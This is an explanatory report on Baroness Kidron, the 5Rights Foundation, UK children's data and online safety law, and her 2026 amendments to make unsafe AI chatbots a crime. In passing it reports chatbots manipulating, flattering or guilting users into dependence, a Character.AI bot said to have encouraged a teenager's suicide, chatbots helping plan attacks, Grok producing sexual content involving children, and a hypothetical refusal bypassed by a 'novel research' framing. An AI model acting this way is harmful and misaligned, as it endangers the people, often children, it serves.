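# Beeban Kidron and the 5Rights Foundation: campaigning on AI and children

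## Beeban Kidron, 5Rights and how a peer changes a law

Beeban Kidron, formally Baroness Kidron, is a British film director who became a legislator. Since 2012 she has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, as a crossbench peer, meaning she belongs to no party. She founded the 5Rights Foundation, a London charity that campaigns for children's rights in digital services, and chaired it until June 2025. Kidron and 5Rights share broadly the same aim, to make technology companies answer for what their products do to children, and in recent years both have turned their attention to artificial intelligence. As a peer, Kidron can propose amendments to bills and force votes on them, while 5Rights relies on research, briefings and lobbying.

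### From a documentary to a charity

Kidron made films for almost thirty years before she entered Parliament. She began with *Carry Greenham Home* (1983), a documentary about the women's peace camp at Greenham Common, made her name with the BBC's *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*, and later directed *Bridget Jones: The Edge of Reason* (2004). In 2006 she co-founded Filmclub, an educational charity that sets up after-school film clubs. She became a life peer in June 2012 on the recommendation of the House of Lords Appointments Commission, which nominates non-party peers.

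Kidron's film *InRealLife*, about teenagers and their relationship to the internet, came out a year later, in 2013. Work on it drew her into a campaign called iRights, whose coalition included the children's charity NSPCC, the teachers' union NASUWT and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The campaign later became 5Rights. The charity dates Kidron's leadership from 2012, but it did not legally exist until 2018. Its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, *5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, has a registration date of 31 May that year.

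The name refers to five rights that children wanted to see online, and the 5Rights Foundation's *Our Story* lists them in their original form:

- the right to remove, which meant deleting what one had posted before turning 18
- the right to know who is using one's information, and for what
- the right to safety and support
- the right to informed and conscious use, including the freedom to switch off
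- the right to digital literacy

5Rights has since rewritten the list, and the current five rights are privacy, safety, development, agency and participation. Digital literacy is no longer a heading, and 5Rights now calls for a high level of privacy and safety "by design and default". A right to privacy by default makes demands on whoever builds the service, whereas teaching digital literacy falls mostly to schools and parents.

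That shift underlies all the campaigns in the following sections, which argue that makers should design for children before they release a product, rather than leave safety to families afterwards. In January 2020, Kidron complained that children and their parents had "all of the responsibility but no control". The American research institute Children and Screens used the same idea as the title of a September 2026 podcast episode with her, *Why the Internet Should be Made Safer for Children*.

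To treat children differently, a company must either know which users are children or treat everyone as a child, and checking ages can intrude on privacy. To address this, Kidron asked during debates on online safety law for strict standards of age checking that also protect privacy. The idea is not to keep children offline. The current list of rights includes a right to explore, play and learn, which would be hard to reconcile with an outright ban.

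### Who runs 5Rights, and who pays for it

Kidron no longer chairs 5Rights, though many profiles still say she does. On 20 June 2025 the 5Rights Foundation (2025) announced that Sir Peter Wanless would succeed her and that she would become honorary president. Wanless had been chief executive of the NSPCC for 11 years and a trustee of 5Rights since 2018. The same announcement named Leanda Barrington-Leach as executive director, and the 5Rights Foundation's *Our team* still lists her first. She came from the European Union's diplomatic service, where she advised the secretary general on strategic communications and disinformation, according to a conference biography, CPDP's *Leanda Barrington-Leach*.

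Kidron gave up control of the charity when her title changed. In English charity law the trustees are responsible for what a charity does, and by April 2026 she was not among the six listed in the Charity Commission's *Trustees 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*. She therefore brought her amendments on AI chatbots to the Crime and Policing Bill after the handover as a peer rather than on the charity's behalf, though the charity may have helped. She still has some ties to 5Rights, as she chairs Digital Futures for Children, a research centre at the London School of Economics whose director is on the 5Rights staff list.

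Elizabeth Denham, one of the charity's six trustees, led the UK's data protection regulator as Information Commissioner when it wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code, the children's data rules that Kidron had pushed through Parliament. Denham joined the board in January 2022, shortly after leaving office. There is nothing improper in that, but it means the charity's knowledge of how the code should work comes partly from the person who issued it.

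5Rights is small. The table's income and spending figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, and its employee numbers come from *5RIGHTS FOUNDATION* on OpenCharities, a site that republishes register data.

| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £1.77m | £1.04m | 11 |
| 2022 | £1.15m | £1.48m | 11 |
| 2023 | £1.47m | £1.80m | 12 |
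| 2024 | £2.03m | £1.38m | 10 |
| 2025 | £1.81m | £1.65m | 14 |

The charity's income varies considerably, and in two of the five years it spent more than it received. At the end of March 2025 it held about £1.68 million in funds, roughly a year's spending. It has since given its spending for 2025/26 as £1.69 million.

Nearly all of the 5Rights Foundation's money comes from institutions. In the year to March 2025, donations and legacies brought in only about £6,000. The foundation's *Transparency* page names 14 funders for 2026, including the Oak Foundation, the Garfield Weston Foundation, the Rothschild Foundation, the Council of Europe, Safe Online and Reset. It gives no amounts, but Oak is the only funder to appear in all five of the page's lists. 360Giving's *5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, drawn from a database in which grant-makers publish their awards, lists three grants between 2018 and July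 2025. They total £625,000, and the largest was £300,000. Many funders do not publish there, so the true total is certainly higher.

5Rights refuses money and in-kind help from technology companies and their charitable arms. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but still allows some donations from fortunes made in technology. Two of its older lists of funders include Omidyar, the name of the philanthropic group that eBay's founder set up.

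The charity has an office in Brussels, where a separate Belgian charity, 5Rights EU, has its own board under Mie Oehlenschläger. 5Rights US is a joint project with Reset, which also funds the charity. The staff list from late 2025 has two posts for UK affairs, two for the EU and two for international work. The charity has also helped the government of Rwanda with a child online protection policy and contributed to the United Nations' guidance on how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. In early 2024, the charity announced in *5Rights expands globally, welcomes new leadership team* that it had appointed to its board Mikiko Otani, a former chair of the UN committee that oversees the convention, and Dorothy Gordon, who chaired a UNESCO programme on access to information.

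### How a peer without a party changes a bill

A crossbencher has no party organisation or ministers to call on, but the way the Lords handles bills makes the position workable. After a general debate at second reading, a bill goes through committee stage and then report stage. At either stage, any peer may table an amendment, a proposed change to the text. In the House of Commons, the Speaker selects which amendments members debate, and the government can limit the time. Neither restriction applies in the Lords, so peers can debate a lone member's amendment and a minister replies to it.

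Beeban Kidron logs her work in the chamber on her website, and much of that work consists of such amendments. They range from a code of practice on educational technology in schools to "red lines" for the most advanced AI systems, which she proposed for a cyber security bill that had no provisions on AI. At committee stage, peers mostly use amendments to test the government. They make the argument, hear the minister's objections and withdraw the amendment. They can then bring it back at report stage with stronger wording.

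Between the two stages, a peer gathers support. Up to four peers can sign an amendment, and a crossbencher will usually want them to come from different parties, because no party has a majority in the Lords. If Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Labour peers all sign, the government's managers know they could be defeated. Kidron introduced her amendments on age checking in the Online Safety Bill with this kind of cross-party backing. She also knew the bill unusually well because she had served on the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined it in draft, as presenters explained in the House of Lords podcast *Protecting children and the union* (about 2022).

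If the minister's answer does not satisfy the peer who moved the amendment, the peer can "divide the House", which means insisting on a vote. Members vote by walking through one of two lobbies, and a majority puts the new wording into the bill. Often the threat of a vote is enough to make ministers bring forward their own version, as happened with the Online Safety Bill. Bereaved parents had struggled to learn what their children had seen online before they died. After these families campaigned, with Kidron's support, the government itself added powers for coroners to obtain the data.

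Peers also vote for measures they do not much like in order to keep an issue under discussion. During the passage of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, Kidron called a proposed restriction on children's use of social media blunt and partial, but said she would vote for it because a government defeat would force the Commons to deal with the subject. A peer's votes therefore may not show which policies they prefer.

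After the Lords amend a bill, it returns to the Commons, where the government normally has a majority and can remove the amendment. The bill then passes back and forth between the Houses in a process Parliament calls ping-pong. Each House can accept the other's position, insist on its own, or offer an "amendment in lieu", which is alternative wording to replace what the other House rejected. If both Houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative, the whole bill falls, so a peer who wants to keep pressing for a change without losing the bill has to keep redrafting the amendment.

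Kidron's longest contest of this kind was over copyright, not children. In 2025 she tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used to train their models. Beeban Kidron records five rounds of ping-pong between the Houses. The Lords backed her repeatedly, the Commons refused each time, and in June the peers gave way. The Act does not require this disclosure, but it does require the government to report on copyright and AI. Her speeches on the bill won an award for parliamentary speech of the year.

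The peers gave way because of convention. Most accept that an unelected House may ask the elected one to think again, several times if need be, but should yield in the end. Ministers could not have used the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, which let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. Those Acts only cover bills that begin in the Commons, and the Data Bill had begun in the Lords. A crossbencher's power is largely the power to delay and embarrass a government until it would rather make a concession than face another round.

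Kidron described how to build support and win amendments despite corporate lobbying and government resistance in *Taking on Big Tech*, a podcast episode of 10 November 2026 from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. She also asked how Parliament can make sure that regulators deliver what a law intended. Her experience with coroners suggests that this may be the harder problem. A few years after coroners gained their new powers, she proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to make the preservation of a dead child's data automatic. She argued that coroners and the regulator had widely failed to use the powers they already had.

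### The Online Safety Act and the two regulators

The regulator in that complaint was Ofcom, and the law was the Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act applies mainly to search engines and to services where users can see what other users post, such as social media. Companies must assess the risk of users seeing illegal content on their service and take steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, the company must do the same for legal content that is harmful to children, such as material that encourages self-harm. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety that July.

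Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had long overseen broadcasting and telecoms before Parliament gave it this job. It writes codes of practice that set out how companies can comply, investigates those that appear not to, and can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Much of the Act's practical effect therefore depends on how Ofcom drafts these codes. Beeban Kidron's *Parliament Matters*, a note on the Hansard Society podcast, includes the delegation of law-making to regulators such as Ofcom among the issues she raised.

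Kidron has accused Ofcom of weakening the Act through timid enforcement. She has also objected that ministers keep giving it new duties without new powers. Both criticisms can be true, but if Ofcom's powers are too weak, Parliament is responsible for some of the timidity. Pressure on the regulator could address timid enforcement, but stronger powers would require another amendment.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the data protection regulator, which enforces the rules on how organisations collect, use and share personal information. Like Ofcom, it can impose heavy fines. Its reach is wider than Ofcom's in one respect, because it covers games and learning apps that collect children's data but carry no posts from other users. The ICO wrote and enforces the Age Appropriate Design Code.

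AI chatbots, which mimic human conversation, do not fit neatly into this division of labour. They handle personal data, so the ICO has a role. But Parliament built the Online Safety Act around what people post and search for, and a chatbot can produce harmful material by itself, in a private exchange with one child. During the committee stage of the Crime and Policing Bill, Kidron asked ministers whether the Act covered large language models, the technology behind these chatbots.

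## The Age Appropriate Design Code

The Age Appropriate Design Code applies to AI chatbots through the personal data they collect, although the ICO completed it more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It started as an amendment to the Data Protection Bill, which brought UK law into line with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The GDPR states that children merit specific protection, but it gave companies little guidance on what that meant for designing an app or game. Kidron led the parliamentary debate on filling that gap, and the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* links to the debate. With the government's support, her amendment became section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

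*Data Protection Act 2018, Section 123* came into force on 23 July 2018. It requires the Information Commissioner to write a code on "age-appropriate design" after consulting children, parents, child development experts and trade associations, among others. The Commissioner must consider children's different needs at different ages and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Any transition period in the first code had to end within 12 months. Kidron therefore only had to persuade ministers to accept a duty to write standards, which was a smaller request than asking them to agree to each standard separately. But the code's contents and enforcement then depended on the regulator.

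The ICO began consulting on a first draft in April 2019. The Secretary of State laid the final version before Parliament on 11 June 2020, the ICO issued it on 12 August, and it came into force on 2 September 2020. Companies had the full 12 months to adapt, until 2 September 2021, which is why 5Rights celebrated the code's fifth anniversary in 2026.

### The fifteen standards

The code covers most online services that handle personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The ICO's *Age appropriate design*, the text of the code, defines "likely" as more probable than not. A company must consider how much its service appeals to children and how well it keeps them out. Saying that the service is aimed at adults does not exempt it. Parliament chose this wording because earlier rules abroad covered only services made for children and missed the ones that children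 were actually using.

The standards, in brief, are:

1. **Best interests:** make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design.
2. **Impact assessments:** assess and reduce the risks that arise from using children's data.
3. **Age-appropriate application:** establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or give everyone the children's protections.
4. **Transparency:** explain the use of data in language that suits the child's age.
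5. **Detrimental use:** do not use data in ways shown to harm children's wellbeing.
6. **Policies:** uphold the service's own published rules.
7. **Default settings:** set privacy to high.
8. **Data minimisation:** collect and keep only what the feature in use needs.
9. **Data sharing:** do not disclose children's data.
10. **Geolocation:** leave location tracking off.
11. **Parental controls:** show the child when a parent is monitoring.
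12. **Profiling:** leave it off.
13. **Nudge techniques:** do not steer children into giving up data or privacy.
14. **Connected toys and devices:** build in the means to meet the code.
15. **Online tools:** help children to use their data rights and report concerns.

A company may depart from the rules on defaults, sharing, location and profiling if it can show a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. Profiling means using data to work out what someone is like or will want, for instance to choose the next video. A company that has a good reason to profile a child must still protect them from harmful effects, such as a stream of content that damages their health.

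The code explains what existing data protection law requires of services that children use, and creates no offence of its own. The ICO and the courts must take it into account where it is relevant. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it handled data fairly. If the ICO concludes that the company broke the underlying law, the fine can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

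### A chatbot and a 13-year-old

The code would apply to a general-purpose AI chatbot that was popular with teenagers and stored a 13-year-old's conversations, because under-18s would probably use the service. It would not apply to a chatbot that specifically offered counselling, since section 123 excludes "preventive or counselling services". A 13-year-old is old enough under UK law to consent to the use of their data, but a company that relied on consent to use a 12-year-old's data would need it from a parent.

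The company must first assess the risks of storing the conversations. It must explain, in words a 13-year-old can follow, that it keeps them and why. It may keep only what it needs for the features the child is knowingly using, so the child should have a separate choice about any chatbot memory that carries over between conversations. Using the conversations to train a new model is hard to justify under that standard. The code also covers inferences, so the company should not by default profile the child's moods or friendships from what they type. It also should not use a bright button to coax the child into allowing this. The child needs an easy way to get the data deleted.

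In a similar case, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap in October 2023 over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, because Snap appeared not to have properly assessed the privacy risks to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO closed the case in May 2024, after Snap produced a more thorough assessment.

None of this governs what the chatbot says. If the 13-year-old asks how to eat less and the chatbot replies with a starvation diet, the company may still have handled the child's data properly. The code does apply in some marginal cases. A company that used a stored record of the child's loneliness to keep them talking could breach the standard on detrimental use, and one whose published rules promised to keep such advice from minors would have to uphold those rules. But the code does not cover the same harmful answer given to a child the system knows nothing about, and Kidron later tried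 to address this through criminal law.

### Evidence of effect

In the main study of the code's results, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted the changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced on their websites between 2017 and 2024. There were 128, and 42 of them came in 2021, the year the transition period ended. Wood classed 63 as changes "by default", such as making teenagers' accounts private from the start, and 37 as tools that someone has to switch on, such as parental controls. The other 28 offered information or support.

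A count like this gives a new menu the same weight as private accounts for every teenager. It cannot show whether companies did what they announced, or whether children came to less harm. The peak in 2021 fits the view that the code drove the changes, but the companies also faced other pressures, including forthcoming online safety laws in the UK and the EU. Publicity can also lead to changes. Wood mentions that in April 2024 Snap switched off a feature that ranked users' closeness to their friends, amid concern that it made children anxious. Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, but only eight replied, none of them fully.

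The study's sponsor had an interest in its findings. Digital Futures for Children, the centre that commissioned it, is a joint initiative of the London School of Economics and 5Rights, and Kidron co-signed the foreword as chair of 5Rights. Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the code. Wood lists every change, so the count is easy to check, but concluding from it that regulation works requires more caution.

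Wood's follow-up two years later examined more directly whether children were safer. It covered 70 platforms, including AI chatbots and games, and recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026. Significant risks persisted, according to the summary in the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). At the four large companies, tools had overtaken defaults as the most common kind of change. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, sees this as a dilution of the code's central idea, because parents have to find, understand and turn on a tool, whereas a default requires no action. The finding counts against the view that the code has succeeded, though it also suits a charity that campaigns for stronger law.

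The ICO was slow to check compliance, and began a systematic review of social media and video platforms only in April 2024. The ICO's *Children’s Code Strategy progress update* (2025) reports that it examined 32 platforms and that 11 made changes. For example, X stopped showing advertisements to children, and Viber turned off personalised advertising for under-18s by default. By August 2026 the ICO put the number of child users affected at close to five million, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). That figure counts children who use a platform that improved something, so it has much the same weakness as Wood's count.

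Large fines have been rare. TikTok's £12.7 million penalty in 2023 was for conduct before the code took effect. In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590, and then fined Reddit £14.47 million. It gave nearly the same reasons in *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026) and *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026). Neither company had properly checked its users' ages or assessed the risks to children, and neither had a lawful basis for using the data of those under 13. Reddit has appealed.

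The ICO's investigation into how TikTok uses teenagers' data to recommend videos, opened in February 2025, is closer to the code's main concerns. TikTok appealed against the ICO's demand for documents, and in December 2025 it still did not have to hand any over. *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026) reports that the ICO has since extended its review by six months and plans to publish findings on its impact this winter.

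### A stronger duty, and a code for schools

Some companies had treated the code as optional. Kidron and the government responded with a joint amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to which she failed to add her copyright measures. The amendment changes Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems by design and by default. A service that children are likely to use must now take into account how best to protect and support them, that they merit specific protection, and that they have different needs at different ages.

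Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that companies already following the code should not find the new duty difficult, while the rest would now be under a clear legal obligation. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code* overstates the change by saying that services must now comply with the code by law. The Act puts the code's core principles into legislation but does not make the code itself binding, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*. A company could still argue that it took children's needs into account and chose a different default from the code's. 5Rights seems to recognise the gap, because *Five years of the Children’s Code* calls on the government to put the code into primary legislation.

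The code also leaves a gap in schools. It covers the kinds of services that companies normally sell, but not public authorities' non-commercial online services. Pupils also have little say over the software their school picks. Kidron therefore used the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to propose an ICO code of practice for educational settings. She also wanted statutory standards on whether educational technology works, and on the systems schools use to filter and monitor what pupils see.

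Beeban Kidron has made more progress on data than on learning, though so far this amounts to a promised code and a consultation. In December 2025 the ICO and the government were discussing secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an existing Act) that would require the ICO to write a code on children's data in educational technology. Ministers later announced a consultation on a certification scheme for these products. Kidron welcomed the scheme, but asked why it would certify only that a product is safe and not that it helps children to flourish in their education.

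### California and free speech

Regulators in Ireland and Australia have taken up similar ideas, and 5Rights also sees the code's influence in Brazil. In the United States, Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Vermont have passed design codes, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Opponents have challenged the Maryland and South Carolina laws in court, but by June 2026 no judge had blocked either. Vermont's law takes effect in January 2027.

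California's version has had the hardest time. The state legislature passed it unanimously in 2022, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before it took effect. NetChoice argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A district court twice blocked the whole Act, in 2023 and 2025, and each time the appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, reinstated parts of it. The latest appeal ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), of 12 March. It took effect on 3 April, and the law firm Wiley set out the position in *April 3 Update* (2026):

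| California's provision | UK standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ages, or protect everyone as a child | 3 | In effect |
| Notices that children can understand | 4 | In effect |
| High-privacy default settings | 7 | In effect |
| Limits on precise location data | 10 | In effect |
| Signal to a child under monitoring | 11 | In effect |
| Impact assessments | 2 | Blocked (free speech) |
| Limits on harmful use, excess data and profiling | 5, 8, 12 | Blocked (vagueness) |
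| No manipulative design, or "dark patterns" | 13 | Blocked (vagueness) |

Courts blocked the impact assessments because California's version made companies judge whether their services might expose children to harmful material. They also blocked the data rules, which depended on terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children", because the judges thought a business could not tell what these terms prohibited. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, adds that the United States has never ratified the UN convention from which the UK code takes the idea of best interests. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the law, recommends that future laws define such terms or avoid them.

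Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. But it failed to overturn the whole Act because it had not gathered the evidence required to show that the law was unconstitutional across a substantial share of its uses, including ride-hailing and ticket sales. NetChoice can try again with more evidence, and the case is back in the district court.

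NetChoice's broader complaint is that the law turns websites into censors. Civil liberties groups shared some of this concern. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed an earlier ruling against the parts on harmful content, but stressed that ordinary privacy protections often raise no constitutional problem. The UK code is less open to this objection because it regulates the use of data, but it still requires companies that profile children to protect them from harmful content, so someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

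### Age checks and exclusion

NetChoice also objects that age checks require collecting sensitive data from adults as well as children. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to evidence that some methods of estimating age need no extra data, and to the option of giving everyone the children's protections instead of estimating age.

High privacy for all users works well for privacy settings, but not for minimum ages. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, and the ICO held that it therefore needed a robust way of keeping them out. Asking users to state their age is not enough. Reddit called its £14.5 million fine "counterintuitive", according to Lexology's *ICO fines Reddit £14.5 million for children’s privacy failures* (2026). Children may get round the checks anyway. In an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, 52% of the children said they would try to, according to MLex's *Over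 half of children would bypass age checks* (2026).

Companies can also satisfy the ICO by shutting children out. The code's stated aim is to protect children within the digital world, not from it. Yet during the ICO's review, Flickr and BeFriend restricted their services to adults, and a third platform, Frog, left the UK. The ICO listed Flickr's restriction and Frog's departure among the changes that had lowered the risk to children. A 15-year-old who posted photographs on Flickr lost access to the site, which is hard to reconcile with the right to explore and play that 5Rights promotes.

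## The attempt to make unsafe AI chatbots a crime

Data protection law has little to do with what a chatbot tells a child, so in 2025 and 2026 Kidron turned to criminal law. The government's Crime and Policing Bill already dealt with AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse. Kidron tried to extend it to general-purpose AI, and to chatbots that help users plan violence or expose children to harm. The Lords rejected her proposed checks on image-making on 2 March 2026, voted for her chatbot offences on 18 March, and voted by a margin of six to drop those offences on 16 April.

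### Tools made for abuse and tools that allow it

The government's bill made it an offence to supply a tool made for generating images of child sexual abuse. Kidron welcomed the offence but said ministers had cut it down from a broader amendment of hers. In a speech republished from the official record in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), she complained that the offence covered only files "deliberately and exclusively" created to generate such images.

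Offenders can also make abuse images with general-purpose AI tools. In committee on 27 November 2025, Kidron cited a 2023 BBC report that people were doing so with Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone can download. Peers soon had a newer example in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A speaker in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* recalled that Grok had publicly generated sexual content, some of it involving children. An offence about purpose-built tools does not cover the companies behind these two systems, because both have ordinary uses.

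In committee, Kidron proposed requiring any online service, including a generative AI service, to assess how likely it was that someone could use it to create CSA images. She brought the proposal back at report stage as Amendment 209, with deadlines added. A company that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Services under the Online Safety Act would have reported to Ofcom, and all others to the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime.

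A company outside the Online Safety Act that failed to agree or carry out those steps would have committed an offence. The agency could then have fined it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The £18 million maximum would have applied to companies with revenue below £180 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine would have been as a share of its revenue. For a company with revenue of £50 million, it would have been over a third of a year's revenue.

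The government preferred to allow testing without requiring it. Trying to make a model produce illegal images can be a crime, so the bill gave authorised testers a defence. Kidron called this "permission, not obligation". Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that her proposed duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that the National Crime Agency should spend its resources on catching offenders. His last point has some merit, because the agency does not normally supervise products. But without the agency, services outside the Act would have had no supervisor until ministers extended Ofcom's remit.

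Hanson said they were about to do so, through an amendment published that day. Kidron had asked officials whether it would cover image models as well as chatbots, and they could not confirm that it would. She offered to back down if the minister would confirm it in the chamber. She then forced a vote, which she expected to lose because the Conservatives were not supporting her, and lost by 121 to 145.

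Later that day, Kidron made a similar complaint about a government offence on tools for making intimate images of adults. She said it covered people who meant to supply such a tool but missed companies that had not bothered to add protections. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, answered that the law very rarely criminalises accidents, and that strict liability offences, which require no proof of intent, are unpopular. Kidron replied that nobody gets "a free pass" for accidentally poisoning children's food. The comparison is a good one, because businesses can be convicted under British food law without proof of intent. However, they have a defence if they can show that they took all reasonable precautions, and it was unclear whether Kidron's chatbot offences would allow the same defence.

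### Amendment 422D and its companions

Kidron moved Amendment 422D on 18 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 18th Mar 2026* (2026) gives its text and the whole debate. The amendment defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system designed to mimic a human when responding to commands or holding conversations. The definition depends on what the system does, so it seems to cover voice assistants and talking toys as well as apps.

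The amendment contained three offences:

- **Supply:** creating or making available a chatbot that produces certain content. This included promoting terrorism or real-world violence, suggesting tactics or targets for it, threatening national security, and encouraging activity that endangers the public.
- **Failure to assess:** making a chatbot available without assessing the risk that it would produce such content.
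- **Failure to act:** finding such a risk and releasing the chatbot without taking steps to reduce it.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison. None of this was specific to children, whom Kidron dealt with mainly in a companion, Amendment 433. The others covered enforcement, defences and redress:

| Amendment | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| 433 | Made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or content harmful to children |
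| 434 | Let Ofcom use its powers against offenders that the Online Safety Act already regulates |
| 435 | Made senior individuals legally responsible for their company's offence |
| 436 | Protected people who test chatbots or enforce the law against them |
| 437 | Let an individual ask a court to act against an imminent risk of serious harm |
| 441A | Set standards for AI search services that are not chatbots |

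Amendment 433 used the Online Safety Act's definition of content harmful to children, so it covered some lawful material, such as encouragement of eating disorders. The supplier of a chatbot that gave a 13-year-old a starvation diet could therefore have been prosecuted.

Kidron said the same amendment would have required suppliers to assess whether a companion chatbot might coerce users or make them dependent, for instance through manipulation or flattery. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed the amendments, told peers that the amendments would prohibit such techniques, and gave the example of bots that make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), from 16 April, he again described the package as outlawing coercive design. A duty to assess a risk is weaker than a ban, and companies could not have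 told from the two accounts which to expect.

### The evidence peers heard

Two weeks before the vote, Megan Garcia had come to Parliament to talk about her son Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself at 14 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. Kidron told the Lords that the chatbot had coerced him and finally encouraged his suicide. This is the family's account, and no court ruled on how far the chatbot was to blame, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026. Kidron said Character.AI had since restricted its service to adults, but that many similar chatbots had no such restriction.

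Kidron also cited new tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan attacks in the United States, including a school shooting and an attack on a synagogue. The tests measured chatbots' responses to researchers, so they don't show whether anyone has carried out an attack with a chatbot's help. But they are directly relevant to Amendment 422D, because a company that had seriously assessed this risk should have found the same thing.

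Some of the other evidence was weaker. Kidron read out a Reddit post in which a parent said that Alexa+, Amazon's AI voice assistant, had interrupted a small girl's story to ask what she was wearing. Lord Alton cited figures from the charity Internet Matters, which found that two-thirds of UK children aged nine to 17 had used AI chatbots. More than a third of these users said using them was like talking to a friend, as did half of the vulnerable children among them. These figures show how many children could be affected, but they don't measure how many are harmed.

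### One forbidden answer

Suppose a company tests its chatbot before launch with thousands of questions about attacks, trains it to refuse them, and records this work. A year later, a user disguises a request as research for a novel, and the chatbot suggests a real target.

The company assessed the risk and took steps to reduce it, so it has committed neither the offence of failing to assess nor the offence of failing to act. But it has made available a chatbot that produces forbidden content, and the supply offence as worded requires neither intent nor knowledge. A court might decide that one answer in millions is not enough to convict, but the text sets no such threshold. A rival that skipped the assessment, but whose chatbot happened never to give a dangerous answer, would be guilty only of failing to assess.

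Hanson told peers that the scheme treated risk assessment and mitigation as a defence. If so, a careful company would probably have avoided criminal liability. But Amendment 422D contained no such defence, and Kidron said only that Amendment 436 would protect people who test chatbots or enforce the law.

This is the weakest part of her proposal because nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never produce a forbidden answer. Read literally, it would have put almost every supplier at risk of prosecution. The two offences about assessing and reducing risk do not have this problem, since a company can avoid committing them by doing that work. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, dismissed the complaint that these two offences were too burdensome, and Baroness Cass said that a plastic bath duck gets a better risk assessment than a chatbot.

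Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked whether the engineer, the employee who pressed the button to publish, or the chief executive would go to prison, and whether Apple would be liable for listing the chatbot in its App Store. Amendment 435 pointed to senior individuals, but the words "otherwise make available" could well cover an app store. Hanson added that a chatbot promoting a boxing match might count as promoting real-world violence. Kidron replied to such criticism that peers had always settled the drafting after agreeing the principle, and she offered to work on it with both sides over the following weeks. Redrafting would have resolved the boxing problem, but the choice between strict liability and a defence for careful companies was also a matter of principle.

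Hanson's most practical objection was that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK. Most of the chatbots Kidron had in mind are American. Amendment 434 would have helped a little, but only with chatbots the Online Safety Act already regulated, because Ofcom can fine foreign services under that Act.

### The government's alternative

The government's rival proposal, Amendment 429B, gave ministers the power to change the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Presenting it, Hanson conceded that the Act had a gap. The Act already covered many AI services, but it could miss a chatbot that answered only from its underlying model, without searching the live internet, and did not let users share content with each other. Kidron had been asking ministers about this gap since the autumn.

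Ministers planned to consult before writing the regulations, which both Houses would have to approve but could not amend. Lawyers call the power to make such regulations a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament. Peers disliked it for different reasons. Lord Young, who runs the Free Speech Union, feared that it could lead companies to scan people's private exchanges with chatbots. Davies warned that a future government could use it to remove the rules on AI altogether.

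The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about whether intent should have to be proved. Content is usually illegal under the Online Safety Act only if it amounts to a crime, and most crimes require a guilty mind, which a chatbot does not have. Hanson accepted that this test works badly for AI and said ministers had designed the power to let them deal with the problem. So the government was willing to penalise companies without proof of intent, as long as the penalty was a regulator's fine rather than prison.

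Kidron had the better case on scope. The government's power covered only illegal content, leaving out manipulative design and content that is lawful but harmful to children. She was also right that the power had no deadline.

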